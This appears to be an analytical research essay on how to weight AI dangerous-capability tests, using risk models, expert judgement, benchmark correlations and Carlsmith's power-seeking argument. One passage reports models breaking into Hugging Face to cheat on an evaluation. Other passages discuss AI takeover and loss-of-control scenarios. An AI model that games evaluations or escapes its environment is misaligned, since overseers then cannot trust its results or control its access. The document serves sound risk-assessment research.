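The differences are large, but the reasons for them are hard to check because the value of information depends on the available interventions, and Marx never lists the ones used in the calculation. With a different list, contradictory policies might fall from third place to last. The formula also gives the value of learning an event's probability, while Marx describes the result as the value of learning whether the event happens. Straub and colleagues distinguish the two because no study can remove pure chance. Even if an evaluation shows how likely attackers are to succeed, it can't show whether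 next year's attack will succeed.

Most of the top events are failures of public health or government, which no test of an AI system measures. A ranking for AI evaluators would also need to link each event to a test result.

Marx reports other limits of the prototype. Marx has no expertise in biological risk and did not fully review the code, almost all of which an AI system wrote. The extraction of the chains cannot be reproduced exactly. Safety filters repeatedly blocked requests to the language model, so the causal model may be missing the risks those requests covered. The merging step accepted only 74% of 50 genuine matches, wrongly accepted 16% of 50 false ones, and left too many near-duplicates in place. Marx advises against basing decisions on the rankings, which show that the calculation is feasible but not which biological risks deserve tests.

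### Questions that would change forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored questions about AI by how much the answers would change people's beliefs. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records). They asked each person which events would greatly change their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions.

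If U is extinction and c is the event in a question, the score is

VOI = P(c) × D[P(U | c), P(U)] + P(not c) × D[P(U | not c), P(U)]

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. McCaslin and colleagues divide the score by its maximum, which gives the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that the answer is expected to remove. For a forecaster who puts extinction at 10%, an event that has a 20% chance of happening and would raise this to 30% scores about 14%. An event that would raise it to 90% but has only a 1% chance of happening scores about 5%.

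Eight superforecasters rated a selection of the questions. The questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. But even the most informative question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffectual, would remove only 6% of the average rater's uncertainty. Ratings varied widely within each group, and one rater's strong opinion was often enough to put a question near the top of the ranking.

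Four to six experts answered each question, and they sometimes disagreed with the superforecasters about whether an event should raise or lower the estimated risk. If extinction-level pathogens became feasible by 2030, the superforecasters would nearly double their estimates of extinction from AI, while the experts would lower theirs by about a fifth. One question the researchers picked at random from the bottom half of an earlier screening ranked second among the experts' questions for 2030. Quick judgements of which questions matter may therefore be a poor way to save effort.

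These scores don't require a causal link. Revenue from deep learning, which is not a step in any attack, ranked second among the superforecasters' questions for 2030, presumably because it indicates how fast AI is advancing. The scores also don't measure whether an answer would change a decision. In the three-step example, learning whether skilled work has a probability of 0.01 or 0.03 would change the forecast threefold and so score well, but it would not help the developer choose a safeguard. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten of the questions to the public on a forecasting platform. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030 whether forecasters update as they predicted.

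### Choosing tests and scoring systems

Information value is a good guide to which test to run next because it can be compared directly with the test's cost. A quicker method ranks proposals for new benchmarks by expected harm multiplied by the share of the risk that existing tests miss. A risk with 30 units of expected harm and 70% coverage would score 9, and an untested risk with 20 units would score 20. This method needs far fewer estimates and helps to find neglected areas. But it would rank the untested risk first even if no benchmark could measure it or nobody would act on the result.

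The same property makes information value a bad way to score an AI system. If the delivery test shows that the probability is 0.6, the expected loss triples from 20 to 60 units, but the value of learning about delivery falls to zero because there is nothing left to learn. A score with these weights would give delivery no weight just after the test revealed the danger. It would also leave out a system already known to triple the success rate at skilled work, although that system would add 40 units of loss. A danger score should count known abilities in full, and its weights should not change because a safeguard became cheaper.

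To calculate information value properly, evaluators need a full risk model, a list of possible actions with their costs and effects, and a description of how uncertain each input is. The calculation can only value answers to questions already in the model, so an open-ended exercise gets no credit for the chance of revealing an unknown pathway. Evaluators who allocated their whole budget this way would stop looking for mistakes in the model.

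## View four: judge the total risk and derive no weights

An evaluator can also do without task weights. They can ask experts how much total damage an AI system will do, without dividing the estimate among tasks. They can count all tests equally, on the grounds that better weights would hardly change the ranking of systems. Or they can set a limit for each dangerous capability and act when a system crosses it.

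### Asking for the total

In 2026 comments on SaferAI's post about its cyber models, AI safety researcher Fabien Roger argued for direct estimates. He would show experts the actual system, with everything known about its abilities, and ask for the median annual risk instead of asking SaferAI's narrow questions about each factor. He doubted that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview revealed much about its potential impact. He expected the direct question to give better estimates even if the narrow questions described the system in detail.

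His reason is that the calculation is less useful in a cyber model than in a reactor study. Multiplying attackers, attempts, success rates and damage adds little to what the experts already know, and it leaves out what Roger calls crucial considerations, any of which could change the total massively. For example, attacks may multiply once they prove profitable. Experts who judge the total can allow for these considerations without writing equations for them. Roger would still ask them to explain their reasoning, with rough models if they like, so that others can check it.

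Jakub Krys of SaferAI replied that experts in its workshops found narrower questions easier to think about and easier to agree on. Roger thought easier agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every part but not on the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and the organisers' model hides that disagreement.

Suppose experts agree that half of attackers can do the planning in the three-step example, 2% can do the skilled work and 20% can manage delivery. An expert who thinks these abilities are unrelated expects one attempt in 500 to succeed. Another, who thinks that anyone capable of the skilled work can also do the rest, expects one in 50, which makes the total ten times higher. SaferAI would catch this disagreement because it asks for each step's probability given success at the previous one. It would miss a disagreement about anything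 its questions don't cover, such as a type of attack outside its nine scenarios.

Krys answered that a broad question can also hide differences in how experts interpret it. Experts often interpret even narrow questions differently, so two people who give different totals may have different attacks in mind. He conceded that averaging over many people's scenarios might be an advantage, as in the "wisdom of the crowds", and that SaferAI had not tested this.

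His other reply was SaferAI's usual argument that a total doesn't show where the risk comes from. Knowing the source matters a lot when choosing a safeguard but less when deciding whether to release a system. Krys would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the broad ones to calibrate the narrow ones, but SaferAI has lacked the time and money to pay experts for both.

Roger also mentioned that one competent group, such as the evaluation organisation METR, could make its best judgement without formally surveying experts, which would take fewer resources. He guessed that narrow questions combined with a risk model would not do much better.

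### Judging parts and judging wholes

Neither side had a direct test of the two methods on AI risk. Krys cited three studies, from 1988, 1994 and 1996, which a textbook on expert judgement presents as evidence that breaking a question into parts gives better estimates than asking it whole. He added that the studies are old and may not apply here, and that combining the answers could cancel the benefit.

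That loss could be large. SaferAI's ransomware model has ten factors. If experts are typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 on each and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.6. If all the errors go in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of 58. Decomposition is therefore worthwhile only if experts' direct guesses of the total risk are less accurate than that, or if someone needs the estimates of the individual factors.

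*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviewed studies that compared people's overall judgements with simple formulas, and concluded that experts are much better at choosing and coding the relevant information than at combining it. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated several features of each and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' ratings of the features did.

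This is evidence against Roger's proposal, but it isn't decisive. Dawes compared people and formulas that had the same information, whereas Roger's experts would know far more about an AI system than anyone could learn from two benchmark scores. The formula for the biopsies was also fitted to known survival times, and nobody has a comparable record of AI-enabled catastrophes.

### Equal weights

Dawes found that formulas with quite arbitrary weights also did well. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes in four of the studies he discussed. The figures for random weights are averages over 10,000 sets of weights, all with the right sign. The last column gives the results for weights that researchers fitted to some of the cases and then tested on others.

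| Prediction | People's judgement | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time and lost to fitted weights only on the psychiatric diagnoses, where researchers had data on 861 patients. Dawes estimates that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per variable to do better than equal weights.

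He also describes bootstrapping, a way to extract weights from direct judgements. A researcher asks an expert to judge many cases, fits a formula to the answers and uses the formula instead of the expert. Evaluators could ask experts to judge the total risk from several dozen hypothetical AI systems with different test scores. This would produce task weights without a fault tree, which partly answers Krys's complaint that totals can't be attributed. Such formulas usually beat the experts they copied, but formulas with random weights did about as well as the fitted ones. The experts knew what to look at and which direction was bad, and their weights added little.

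The mathematical reason is that two weighted sums of the same scores tend to be similar. If X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8. *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) gives a more general result for standardised scores, which have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. According to the paper, if the k scores are uncorrelated and the correct coefficients are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, giving every score a coefficient of 0.5 should lose less than k/96 of the variance explained. The proof leaves out a factor of two. The average squared error in each coefficient is 1/48, so the expected loss is k/48. For three scores, that is about 6% rather than 3%, which is still small.

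The Birnbaum shares in the three-step example (3.5%, 87.7% and 8.8%) are much further apart than Wainer's theorem allows. Their effect is easy to calculate directly, however. Suppose evaluators have one standardised score for each step and every pair of scores has the same correlation r. If Q is the sum of the squared weights, here 0.778, the correlation between the weighted total and the equally weighted total is

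√[ (1 + 2r) / (3 × (r + (1 − r) × Q)) ]

With r = 0.7, this is 0.93. Even a risk model that puts almost nine-tenths of the weight on one step would produce nearly the same scores as a plain average. If the scores are normally distributed, the two totals would rank about one in eight pairs of systems in opposite orders.

Equal weights are exactly right when a pathway has no alternatives. The expected loss is then a product, so its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of the factors, which is also why the three elasticities are equal. An evaluator who knew how each system changed the step probabilities could add their logarithms with equal weights and rank the systems perfectly. But benchmark scores are not logarithms of probabilities, and real risk models have several pathways.

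A compromise is to move the weights partway towards equality. A blog post that borrows Dawes's title, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, outlines a statistical model that does this, though its author had never tried it. In the example, weights halfway between the derived weights and equal weights would be about 18%, 61% and 21%. With r = 0.7, the resulting total correlates at 0.98 with both the weighted total and the plain average, so an evaluator who is unsure which is right would lose little by using the halfway weights.

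### How closely test scores move together

All of this depends on r, and scores on general AI benchmarks are strongly correlated. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. An earlier study of 591 models and twelve tests, summarised in *One Capability or Many?* (2026), found a mean correlation of 0.73. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) mentions another study with a mean of 0.56. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explains 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models.

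These figures probably overstate the correlation among the systems evaluators would want to compare. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Its data for one benchmark cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and an evaluator doesn't need a danger score to tell those two apart. Some pairs of tests are also much less closely related. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge, but that figure is very uncertain because there are few models per pair of tests, sometimes only five.

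Evidence about dangerous capabilities is thinner. Epoch AI's general index of AI ability contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so its *Domain-specific ECI* adds 34 to build a separate cyber index. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes progress on the skills used in cyberattacks as uneven. AI systems had become particularly good at finding flaws in publicly available code but lacked the precise numerical reasoning needed to break encryption. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models and found correlations of only 0.33 to 0.56 between measures of hazardous chemical and biological knowledge, resistance to misuse, and the harmfulness of the answers given. Resistance to misuse is a safeguard rather than a skill, so this doesn't settle how closely dangerous skills are correlated. If the correlation between them were 0.4, the two totals in the example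 would have a correlation of 0.83 and would rank almost one in five pairs of systems in opposite orders.

The case for equal weights applies mainly to capability scores, and is weaker when a danger score also covers how a system tends to behave. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested whether models choose harmful actions when they have the chance, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and safe behaviour. When scores are uncorrelated, the totals in the example have a correlation of 0.65 and rank more than a quarter of pairs differently.

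### Rankings, losses and missing skills

Even a correlation of 0.93 only describes how systems compare with each other. If every system became ten times as dangerous, their standardised scores would stay the same. Equal weights can therefore help choose which of twenty systems to examine first, but they can't show whether any system exceeds a limit on expected loss. Dawes defends correlation as a measure because most social choices involve picking the best of several options, but deciding whether to release an AI system often doesn't.

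A high correlation across many systems is also weak evidence that the two scores agree on an unusual one. Suppose one system is 3 standard deviations above average at skilled work and average at the other two steps, while another is 1.5 above average at all three. A plain average gives the specialist 1.0 and the all-rounder 1.5. Weighting by the Birnbaum shares gives them 2.6 and 1.5. Evaluators who used the plain average would rank the two in the wrong order, which is a serious error if they care most about rare, dangerous systems.

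How common such systems become depends on why scores are correlated. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two explanations. The common factor may be "deep", meaning that one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, or "contingent", for example because developers train for everything at once. If it is contingent, a developer who made other choices could break the pattern. The "Claudiness" component is an example. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes it as strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models. However, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK AI Security Institute regards the cyber skills of recent models as a byproduct of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, which would suggest a deep factor.

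Some developers now try to remove dangerous skills. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping attack code and malware out of a model's training data, and calls the resulting model's offensive ability "competent but clearly bounded". Such a filter may only slightly weaken the correlation between general ability and hacking skill. Suppose a developer's old model scored 30% on a hacking test, and its new model scores 80% with a filter but would have scored 90% without one. The filter would remove a sixth of the gain. A hacking score guessed from the new model's general ability would be too high, but not by much.

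Removal after training can be more selective. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a method that reduced a model's score on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, while largely preserving its other abilities. The review cautions that a lower score doesn't prove the capability is gone. If such methods become common, general ability will predict dangerous ability less well, and evaluators will have more reason to weight dangerous skills separately.

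### Comparisons and capability thresholds

Weights are unnecessary when one system is at least as capable as another on every test. Any total that rises with each score will then put the two in the same order, whether it is a plain average or a full risk model. Dawes gives the example of the Denver police, who wanted a new type of bullet in the 1970s. Policymakers could not agree on how to weigh stopping power against the risk of injury and harm to bystanders. Researchers used equal weights and found a bullet that was better than the existing one on every criterion. All but eight of the candidates were clearly inferior to some other candidate, so any sensible weighting would have picked one of those eight.

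The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses a comparison of this kind. The model performed at or below the level of similar open models on a set of chemical and biological tests. This supports the conclusion that releasing it adds little danger, since attackers could already get something at least as capable, but it doesn't show that the existing models are safe. The comparison also fails when a new model is better on one test and worse on another.

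A capability threshold specifies an ability that triggers safeguards whatever a system's other scores are, whereas a weighted total allows low scores elsewhere to offset a very dangerous one. One company's threshold, reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is met when an AI system enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. The company's tests include public benchmarks and comparisons with experts. Jackson and colleagues connect thresholds with the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable rather than open to trade-offs.

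The most serious objection is that a threshold contains an unstated judgement about acceptable risk. SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* illustrates this with a conversation its staff say they have often had. One person thinks a company's safeguards are too weak for a given level of capability, because a particular threat could kill more than a million people and is quite likely. The other puts the chance at about 5% and, when asked, considers that acceptable. They disagree about the probability and perhaps about how much risk is acceptable, and no test of the AI system can settle the second question. A threshold leaves both judgements unstated, so critics have no specific claim to dispute.

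Thresholds can also contain hidden weights. Suppose a developer adds safeguards if an AI system raises the probability of planning by 0.1 or that of skilled work by 0.02. These thresholds imply that a given gain in skilled work matters five times as much as the same gain in planning, but the ratio of their Birnbaum values is 25. The developer would therefore add safeguards at 4 units of added loss a year for planning but only at 20 units for skilled work, probably without intending the difference.

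Murray and colleagues object that separate thresholds miss combinations of capabilities, and their objection applies here too. If safeguards were triggered only when the probability of a single step doubled, a system that doubled planning alone would trigger them at a loss of 40 units a year, but a system that multiplied all three probabilities by 1.9 would raise the loss to 137 without triggering them.

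Defenders of thresholds can reply that they need an observable rule now, while risk estimates remain disputed. SaferAI acknowledges that there is little public research on how to translate capabilities into risk. But meeting the objection requires an estimate of the total risk at each threshold and a statement of how much risk is acceptable. Experts could judge the total risk directly, as Roger suggests, and the developer would still not need a weight for any task.

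## Whether weights survive a change in the model's structure

Deriving task weights, unlike judging only the total risk, requires specifying how the harm would come about, because two causal risk models can agree on the total and still give nearly opposite weights.

In the three-step example, ten attempts a year and success probabilities of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.2 give an expected loss of 20 units a year. Suppose the analysts overlooked a substitute for skilled work that succeeds half the time. Attackers can try both, so the middle step becomes an OR gate with a probability of 1 − 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51. For the loss to stay at 20 units, attempts must be much rarer, at about 0.39 a year:

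Expected loss = 0.392 × (0.5 × 0.51 × 0.2) × 1,000 = 20 units a year

| | Original model | Model with substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 0.39 |
| Attempts that succeed | 1 in 500 | 1 in 20 |
| Expected loss | 20 | 20 |
| Birnbaum importance of planning | 40 | 40 |
| Birnbaum importance of skilled work | 1,000 | 20 |
| Birnbaum importance of delivery | 100 | 100 |
| Weight of Suite X | 9 | 8 |
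| Weight of Suite Y | 10 | 0.2 |

Adding a substitute for skilled work to the model moves skilled work from the most important step to the least important. Planning and delivery keep their values because every attack still needs them and the total loss is the same. Suite Y, which helps only with skilled work, had slightly more weight than Suite X, which mostly helps with planning, but X now has 98% of their combined weight.

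A weaker substitute would also matter. Even one as hard as skilled work would halve the importance of skilled work, to 495, with the total again held at 20. If the substitute's probability of success were about 0.15, skilled work would be as important as delivery, and at about 0.32 it would be as important as planning. The type of gate also matters. If attackers always took the easier route instead of trying both, skilled work would have no weight until an AI system made it more than 50% likely to succeed.

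### Evidence that fits both models

Records of past losses can't show which model is right. Both predict 0.02 successes a year, or one every 50 years, with 1,000 units of harm each time. If attempts occur at random times, the two models give the same probability to every possible history of losses, so a longer record would not help distinguish them.

Records of failed attempts could help distinguish the two models. The original model predicts ten attempts a year, with 98% of those that get past planning failing at skilled work. The other predicts one attempt every two and a half years, with only about half of those that get past planning failing at the next stage. But such records are scarce, and Jackson and colleagues note that historical data often show that an incident occurred but give little detail about the tools or AI capabilities involved. Such data help set a model's total but reveal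 little about the steps that produce it.

The arrival of AI provides another test of the two models. An AI system that tripled the success rate at skilled work would triple the loss in the original model but raise it by 4% in the model with the substitute. Under the original model, successful attacks would come every 17 years instead of every 50. The difference would take decades to notice, and evaluators need the weights sooner.

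### How finely to divide the steps

Analysts who agree on the pathway can divide it into different steps. Suppose one team splits delivery into reaching the target and getting past its defences, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5. The product is still 0.2, so the risk is the same. But the model now has four factors, each with an elasticity of 1, and two of them belong to delivery. If evaluators weight by elasticity, delivery's share rises from one third to one half.

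Birnbaum shares move the other way. The two parts of delivery have slopes of 50 and 40, compared with 100 for the undivided step, so delivery's share falls from 8.8% to 8.0%. The drop is larger for a hard step. Splitting skilled work into two stages with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 lowers its share from 88% to 68%, and splitting it finely enough can hide that it is a bottleneck.

The chain rule corrects for this if the estimates are consistent. A task that raises the probability of delivery from 0.2 to 0.22 adds 0.02 × 100 = 2 units of loss. In the divided model, the same improvement could be a rise from 0.4 to 0.44 at the first part, which also adds 0.04 × 50 = 2 units because the larger rise offsets the smaller slope. But experts may give much the same answer to each question, however many questions there are. If they say that an AI system makes every step it helps with 20% more likely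 to succeed, the system adds 4 units when delivery is one step and 8.8 when delivery is two.

Participants in the workshop behind the paper by Jackson and colleagues doubted that the available data justify very detailed models. A more detailed model also has more dependencies to estimate, since five parameters form ten pairs that might be correlated and ten parameters form 45. Most current models assume that parameters are independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping malware avoid detection. A coarse model combines some of these parameters into a single step, so an expert can allow for their dependence when estimating that step.

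### Conjunctive and disjunctive arguments

People disagree most about the model's structure on the question of whether AI systems could permanently take power from humanity. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks this possibility into six premises about the period up to 2070. Each premise's probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. The last column gives each premise's share of the weight if Birnbaum importance sets the weights.

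| Premise | Probability | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand the value of power | 65% | 15% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 12% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 24% |
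| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 15% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 24% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 10% |

Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises gives about 5%. He called this estimate highly unstable. His low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and in May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10%. The new weights depend on which premises changed, not only on the total. If the total had doubled because the fifth premise went from 40% to 80%, that premise's share of the weight would have fallen from 24% to 14%. The shares would have changed much less if several premises had each become slightly more likely.

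These weights apply to claims about the world, and test results are relevant to only some of them. For example, tests of whether a system conceals its aims are relevant to the third premise, but no test of an AI system is relevant to the sixth.

Carlsmith also gave a version with three premises: the systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones (35%), and deployed systems cause the catastrophe (20%). The product is again about 5%. The Birnbaum shares are 16%, 30% and 53%, close to the 15%, 36% and 49% for the corresponding groups in the six-premise version. Weights based on elasticities, which are equal for every premise, would be a third each in the three-premise version but 17%, 33% and 50% for the same groups in the six-premise version. Birnbaum weights are fairly robust to this regrouping, partly because Carlsmith made the probabilities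 in the two versions consistent.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, objected to the method because people who want to sound reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability near 50%. The probabilities for n steps then multiply to about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the format. His own quick estimates came to 77% with three premises and 69% with six, so the longer list lowered his answer even though he was watching for the effect.

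Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had named this error the multiple-stage fallacy. In a passage quoted in Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky first complains that forecasters fail to update on the earlier stages when they estimate the later ones. *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, uses the example of Donald Trump's route to the Republican nomination. It says that prediction markets that gave Trump a 75% chance in late March must have implied something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. A forecaster who finds such figures overconfident can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages.

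The bias affects weights as well as totals, because a pull towards the middle raises small probabilities and lowers large ones. The shares would stay the same if experts understated every probability by the same proportion. Suppose the true probabilities at two necessary steps are 0.98 and 0.02, and experts give 0.7 and 0.1. The hard step should have 49 times the Birnbaum importance of the easy one, but the experts' figures make it only seven times as important. Cautious answers can therefore hide the bottleneck in a long chain.

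Carlsmith had listed similar worries in the original paper and described the estimate as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. But he warned that shortening an argument can hide necessary conditions. In reply to Soares, he argued that arguments differ in how many separate conditions they contain. For example, anyone who predicts that a person will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning during a shark attack should multiply several small probabilities. If one underlying factor makes several premises true, that factor should itself be a premise.

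### When many things must go right

Soares's other objection, in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), is that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many conditions to be met. These include political conditions that leave enough time, solutions to the technical problems, and competent decisions within the leading AI organisation. Failure at any one of them could be enough for catastrophe, which makes ruin disjunctive, like the output of an OR gate. Soares put the probability of ruin above 90%.

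Which event deserves the most weight depends on whether harm requires every step in a sequence or only one failure. In comments on Carlsmith, Soares illustrates the second case with three requirements for survival: enough time (50% likely), an easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). Soares doesn't endorse these figures, which imply a 22.5% chance of survival. The probabilities of failure are 50%, 25% and 40%, and a small rise in each increases the probability of ruin by 0.45, 0.30 and 0.375 times that rise, respectively. The probability of ruin is therefore most sensitive to the most likely failure, whereas the probability that an attack needing every step succeeds is most sensitive to the least likely step.

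The number of requirements also matters. If survival required ten independent successes, each with a 50% chance, its probability would be about 0.1%. Guaranteeing one success would raise this only to about 0.2%, so no single test could have much weight. In a conjunctive model, by contrast, blocking any one step prevents the harm altogether.

Multiplying probabilities across a long list of requirements can mislead, as it can with a long list of premises. Soares acknowledges that moderate guesses of about one half for each part push a six-part disjunctive argument towards a probability of 63 in 64. Carlsmith answered that the three requirements are not strictly necessary, since humanity might survive a short timeline or solve an easy technical problem with a mediocre research culture. In the 2022 post, Soares concedes that the requirements trade off against each other and are correlated. A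 society that handles one well will probably handle the others well, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of their separate probabilities.

This concession may matter more for weights than the choice between AND and OR. Suppose there is a 10% chance that society is competent. A competent society meets each of three requirements with probability 0.9, and an incompetent one meets each with probability 0.1. The chance of survival, which depends on meeting all three, is 7.4%, but treating the requirements as independent gives 0.6%. Raising the probability of competence by one percentage point increases the chance of survival eight times as much as raising the probability of any one requirement by a point. Weights derived from a model that includes only the requirements would leave out competence, their common cause.

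The right structure can also depend on the deadline. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) multiplies a chain of conditional probabilities and warns that this method can fail to model parallel routes. The same framework gives about 41% for 2100. A war, pandemic or depression could delay AI past 2043 but would leave time to recover by 2100, so avoiding such a disruption is a necessary step only for the earlier date. Annual risk models have the same problem, because an attacker who fails in December may succeed in January, when the next year's estimate begins.

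### Putting rival structures in one model

One response is to include the disagreement in the model. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to do this for the whole debate about catastrophic AI risk. The project builds on Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of the main disagreements. It adds different routes to highly capable AI, rival accounts of how fast capabilities will grow, the effects of safety research, and several ways people could lose control.

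*Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* represents each disputed hypothesis as a node, with connections that lead to the probabilities of various failure scenarios. For example, one node is whether advanced AI will pursue goals as an agent. This affects whether an AI system is likely to try to modify itself, which affects how quickly capabilities could grow. People who disagree can enter their own probabilities and see how the result changes. In *Modeling and interpreting expert disagreement about artificial superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy used a model called ASI-PATH to do something similar for a single dispute, between Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel.

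In the three-step example, the new node would represent whether the substitute exists. A user who is sure that it doesn't gets an importance of 1,000 for skilled work, and one who is sure that it does gets 20. The model shows exactly what the two users disagree about, which is an advantage over two separate models.

However, a node can represent only a disagreement that someone has noticed. Also, some arrows in the MTAIR model are not causal and mean only that one fact is evidence for another. A slope calculated along such an arrow would measure how informative the evidence is. Evaluators could not use it as a contribution to expected loss, because changing the evidence would not change the risk.

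### Pathways without an attacker

Leaving out a whole pathway has a different effect from leaving out an alternative to one step. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's post about its method, acknowledges that nobody can model every attack. All nine of SaferAI's scenarios have human attackers. Touzet and colleagues use "threat modeling" only for cases with an adversary who intends harm, and treat it as one part of risk modelling. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) points out that some AI risks have no clear threat actor, and maps pathways for six risks, including sudden and gradual loss of control.

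Musheno describes a break-in at Hugging Face that had no human attacker behind it. OpenAI's models were looking for information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. SaferAI's factors for the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes don't fit such a case, because its frequency depends more on how many AI agents people run and what those agents can access. None of the nine models would give any weight to a test of whether a system stays inside its assigned environment, but a model of this pathway could give it a great deal. However, a single incident during an evaluation is weak evidence about how much loss to expect from the pathway.

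If the missing pathway shares no steps with the modelled one, the weights of the modelled steps keep their ratios, but their shares of the new total shrink. Shared steps can change the order of the weights. Suppose an AI system acting on its own causes another 20 units of loss a year, and this pathway also requires planning, which succeeds with probability 0.1. A task that raises the probability of successful planning by the same amount on both pathways now has a slope of 40 + 200 = 240, which puts planning ahead of delivery, at 100.

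Workshop participants suggested that many current models give lower bounds on risk because they cover only some scenarios. Jackson and colleagues still consider such models useful for comparing interventions, but less suitable for setting thresholds. A model that gives a lower bound on total risk can still overstate an individual weight. If the substitute exists and people still make ten attempts a year, the original model understates the loss as 20 units when the true figure is 510, but it overstates the importance of skilled work as 1,000 when the true figure is 500.

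Some pathways may not divide into steps. Chin classifies biological and chemical weapons as linear risks, with a direct route from misuse to harm, and contrasts them with risks that arise from feedback loops or from small failures that interact. In these cases, each component can work as intended while the whole system fails. Chin gives no probabilities for the six risks, so this work can help evaluators find missing pathways but not decide how much weight to move.

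### Scenario models and Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues compare two proposed frameworks with different structures. SaferAI's framework models individual attacks step by step. The other, a Bayesian-network framework from a team that Jackson led, represents the conditions, including the strength of defences, that together determine whether a cyber threat crosses a risk threshold, rather than the steps of individual attacks. Crossing the threshold could trigger a response such as a pause in deployment or a mandatory audit.

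The two frameworks' weights would measure different quantities. A slope in SaferAI's models is dollars of damage per unit of probability, while a slope in the network would be the change in the probability of crossing the threshold. If the threshold concerns disasters, a capability that adds steadily to minor fraud could have a large weight in SaferAI's models and almost none in the network.

The scenario model and the network can also go wrong in different ways. A scenario model can omit an alternative way to complete a step, or a whole scenario, and it usually assumes a fixed level of defence. The network includes defences and can represent common causes directly, but it describes the attack in less detail, so it has fewer nodes to which a narrow test can be attached. For example, a test suite that measures one stage of an intrusion might inform only a general node for offensive capability,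 where its effect is harder to judge.

Jackson and colleagues, who include people behind each proposal, don't run both frameworks on the same case, so they can't measure how far the weights would differ. They conclude that different questions may need different models, such as one with a clear boundary for setting a threshold and one with accurate causal pathways for choosing safeguards. Setting task weights for a danger score is more like choosing safeguards, so scenarios suit it better, provided they include the important alternatives.

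### Averages, ranges and shared rankings

Evaluators who can't decide between structures could average them. Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models and point to Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by the probability that it predicts best, given the data. In weather forecasting, this method produces well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than the raw collection of forecasts. But weather forecasters soon observe the outcomes they need to weight their models. The two models in the example predict the same losses, so records of losses would never change an initial 50:50 split between them.

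With that split, the result depends on what evaluators average. The table gives shares among the original three steps.

| Step | Original model | Model with substitute | From averaged slopes | From averaged shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 3.5% | 25% | 6% | 14% |
| Skilled work | 88% | 12% | 78% | 50% |
| Delivery | 8.8% | 63% | 15% | 36% |

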